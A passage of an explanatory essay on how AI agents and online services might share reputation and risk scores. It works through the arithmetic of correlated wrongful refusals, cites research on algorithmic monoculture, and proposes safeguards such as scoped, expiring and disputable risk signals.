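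Tomašev and colleagues separate reputation, a public history of someone's conduct, from trust, the threshold that each person or agent sets for a particular task. Someone with a fair reputation might be trusted to deliver a parcel but not to look after a child. They also prefer a collection of signed credentials, each about one skill or kind of task, to a single score. A translator who misses a deadline would then not necessarily lose work as a driver.

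Other parts of the proposal could spread mistakes quickly. If an agent gives a job to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third party, the first agent would rely on the second's signed report of how well the third party did. If the third party is a human worker, a client they have never dealt with could score them. The framework would also cancel an agent's permissions along the whole chain if its reputation suddenly dropped. That would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but one false report could interrupt several jobs at once. The researchers suggest damping sudden changes in reputation to keep the market stable, which would also give people time to answer an accusation. They also want contracts to protect workers as well as clients, with compensation for cancelled tasks.

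### What changes when services share scores

Suppose five services each wrongly refuse 1% of honest people. If their errors are independent, 4.9% of honest people (1 − 0.99⁵) are refused by at least one service, and one in ten billion (0.01⁵) is refused by all five. If the services instead use one shared score with the same error rate, only 1% of honest people are refused, but all five services refuse them.

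Services can also keep their own scores and pool the resulting flags. They might refuse anyone flagged by at least one of the five services, or only people flagged by at least two. The table shows what happens to 100,000 honest people and 1,000 abusers who apply to all five.

| | Separate scores | One shared score | Pooled, one flag is enough | Pooled, two flags needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people refused at least once | 4,901 | 1,000 | 4,901 | 98 |
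| Honest people refused by all five | 0 | 1,000 | 4,901 | 98 |
| Wrong refusals in total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 24,505 | 490 |
| Abusers accepted by at least one service | 410 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If a shared score is no more accurate than separate ones, the total numbers of wrong refusals and successful abusive applications stay the same, but the wrong refusals fall on fewer people. With separate scores, the 1,000 abusers each apply to five services, and about 500 of their 5,000 applications succeed. With a shared score, 100 abusers succeed at all five services, which also makes 500 successful applications.

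Concentrating refusals on the same people is harmful if being refused by all five services is more than five times as bad as being refused by one. Suppose one refusal costs an honest person $20 while other services still accept them, but losing all five costs $5,000. Separate scores then cost honest people a total of $100,000, and a shared score costs them $5 million. To bring that down to $100,000, the shared score could wrongly refuse only 0.02% of honest people, one-fiftieth of the original rate. This concern is much weaker for free trials of AI products than for bank accounts or for apps that provide most of a driver's income.

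Refusing people at all five services after a single flag is the riskiest rule for honest people, because one service's mistake excludes them from all five. Requiring two flags is much better, because two independent systems seldom make the same mistake. This rule almost eliminates abuse and wrongly excludes 98 people, who lose $490,000 in total. That is still more than the $100,000 lost under separate scores, so the two-flag rule would be worthwhile only if each successful abuse did more than about $780 of damage. Sharing is therefore easier to justify for stolen cards and serious threats than for small losses.

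The two-flag result depends on the errors being independent. Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations use the same algorithm or algorithms with common parts, gives reason to doubt that they would be. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that compete to hire from the same candidates. Each firm can do better by switching to a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement, yet under certain conditions the firms together end up with worse employees. This is partly because, when firms judge separately, a good candidate whom one firm underrates still has a chance at another.

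*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how much different systems fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two services each wrongly refuse 1% of honest people and their errors are independent, 0.01% of honest people would be refused by both. If the actual share is 0.5%, the ratio is 50. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably shared more failures. Two fraud tools trained on data from the same payment network could also share failures, even if competing companies sold them.

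*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that classify text, speech and images, and found that for each task, all the available systems got some of the same cases wrong. When one system improved, it rarely fixed the cases that all the others also failed on. None of these systems scored anyone's trustworthiness, so the effect may be larger or smaller in trust scoring. But if many agents use the same few language models to judge people, a shared bias about dialect or age could lead several agents to refuse the same person, even though the refusals appear independent.

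Copied flags would undermine the two-flag rule even more directly. If one service wrongly flags a woman, and a second refuses her because of that flag and records its own, a third service will see two flags. The third service would need to know who first observed the problem to tell whether the second flag adds any evidence.

### How to stop a mistake from spreading

The permission to pay in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's sample payment request is a model for safer risk signals. It applies to one merchant and one checkout, caps the amount, and expires. The risk signal in the same request has no such limits, and its only fields are the type, the score and the action. The protocol could let signals include which company first observed the problem and when, what recipients may use the signal for, when it expires, and where the buyer can dispute it. Most of this information would not help a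 fraudster.

Limits on reuse matter because a score can be reasonable for one decision and unfair for another. A high chance that an issuer will decline a card may justify asking for a different card, but it is weak evidence of whether the buyer would be a good tenant. Contracts between companies can forbid reuse, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a seller had added the score to its customer file. Sending the seller only the action, such as asking for a different card, would leave it with less to store.

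Services can often avoid sharing a reputation by asking for proof of one fact. With the disclosure method that AP2 uses, a driver could prove they have valid insurance without revealing their address, and a new user could prove they have no other account. Such a credential doesn't include past suspicions about the person. But it can't show what someone intends to do, and the organisation that issues it can make mistakes. If every service demands the same credential, anyone the issuer wrongly rejects is shut out of all of them, just as with a shared score. Services should accept proof from several issuers to reduce this risk.

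A deposit could help newcomers who have no record. Suppose that an abuser gains $20 of free computing if undetected and nothing if caught, and that the service catches 90% of abusers and keeps their deposits. Abuse becomes unprofitable once the deposit exceeds 0.1 × 20 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22. If the service wrongly flags 1% of honest users, the deposit costs each honest user about two cents on average. For a fraud worth $500, the deposit would have to be about $56. Some honest people can't spare that much, and 1% of the honest users who paid it would lose it. A thief might also pay with a stolen card. A company that keeps forfeited deposits has a financial reason to find violations, as Michigan's agency did. Giving the money to a third party would remove that incentive. No affordable deposit would match the harm from threats of violence or serious hacking.

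Expiry dates work only if every copy of the score includes them. Otherwise, the company that made the flag may delete it after a year while a recipient keeps it for six years. A recipient could also restart the expiry period by issuing its own flag based on the old one, which is another reason to record the date of the original observation.

Corrections are harder to deliver than expiry dates because everyone who has a copy of the score needs a new message. Suppose a company sends a wrong score to five services, and each passes it to five more. If every sender has a 90% chance of forwarding the correction to each recipient, about five of the 30 services will keep the wrong score on average. Most of these will be in the second round, where the correction has to be sent successfully twice. Corrections would be more reliable if recipients looked up the current score each time instead of storing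 a copy, but the company holding the score would then learn of every check on the person being scored.

Stripe already notifies both the agent and the seller when an agent revokes one of its payment tokens, and the seller can no longer use that token to create a payment. A processor could send the same kind of notice when it withdraws a risk signal, and the seller could then offer the customer another chance to place the order.
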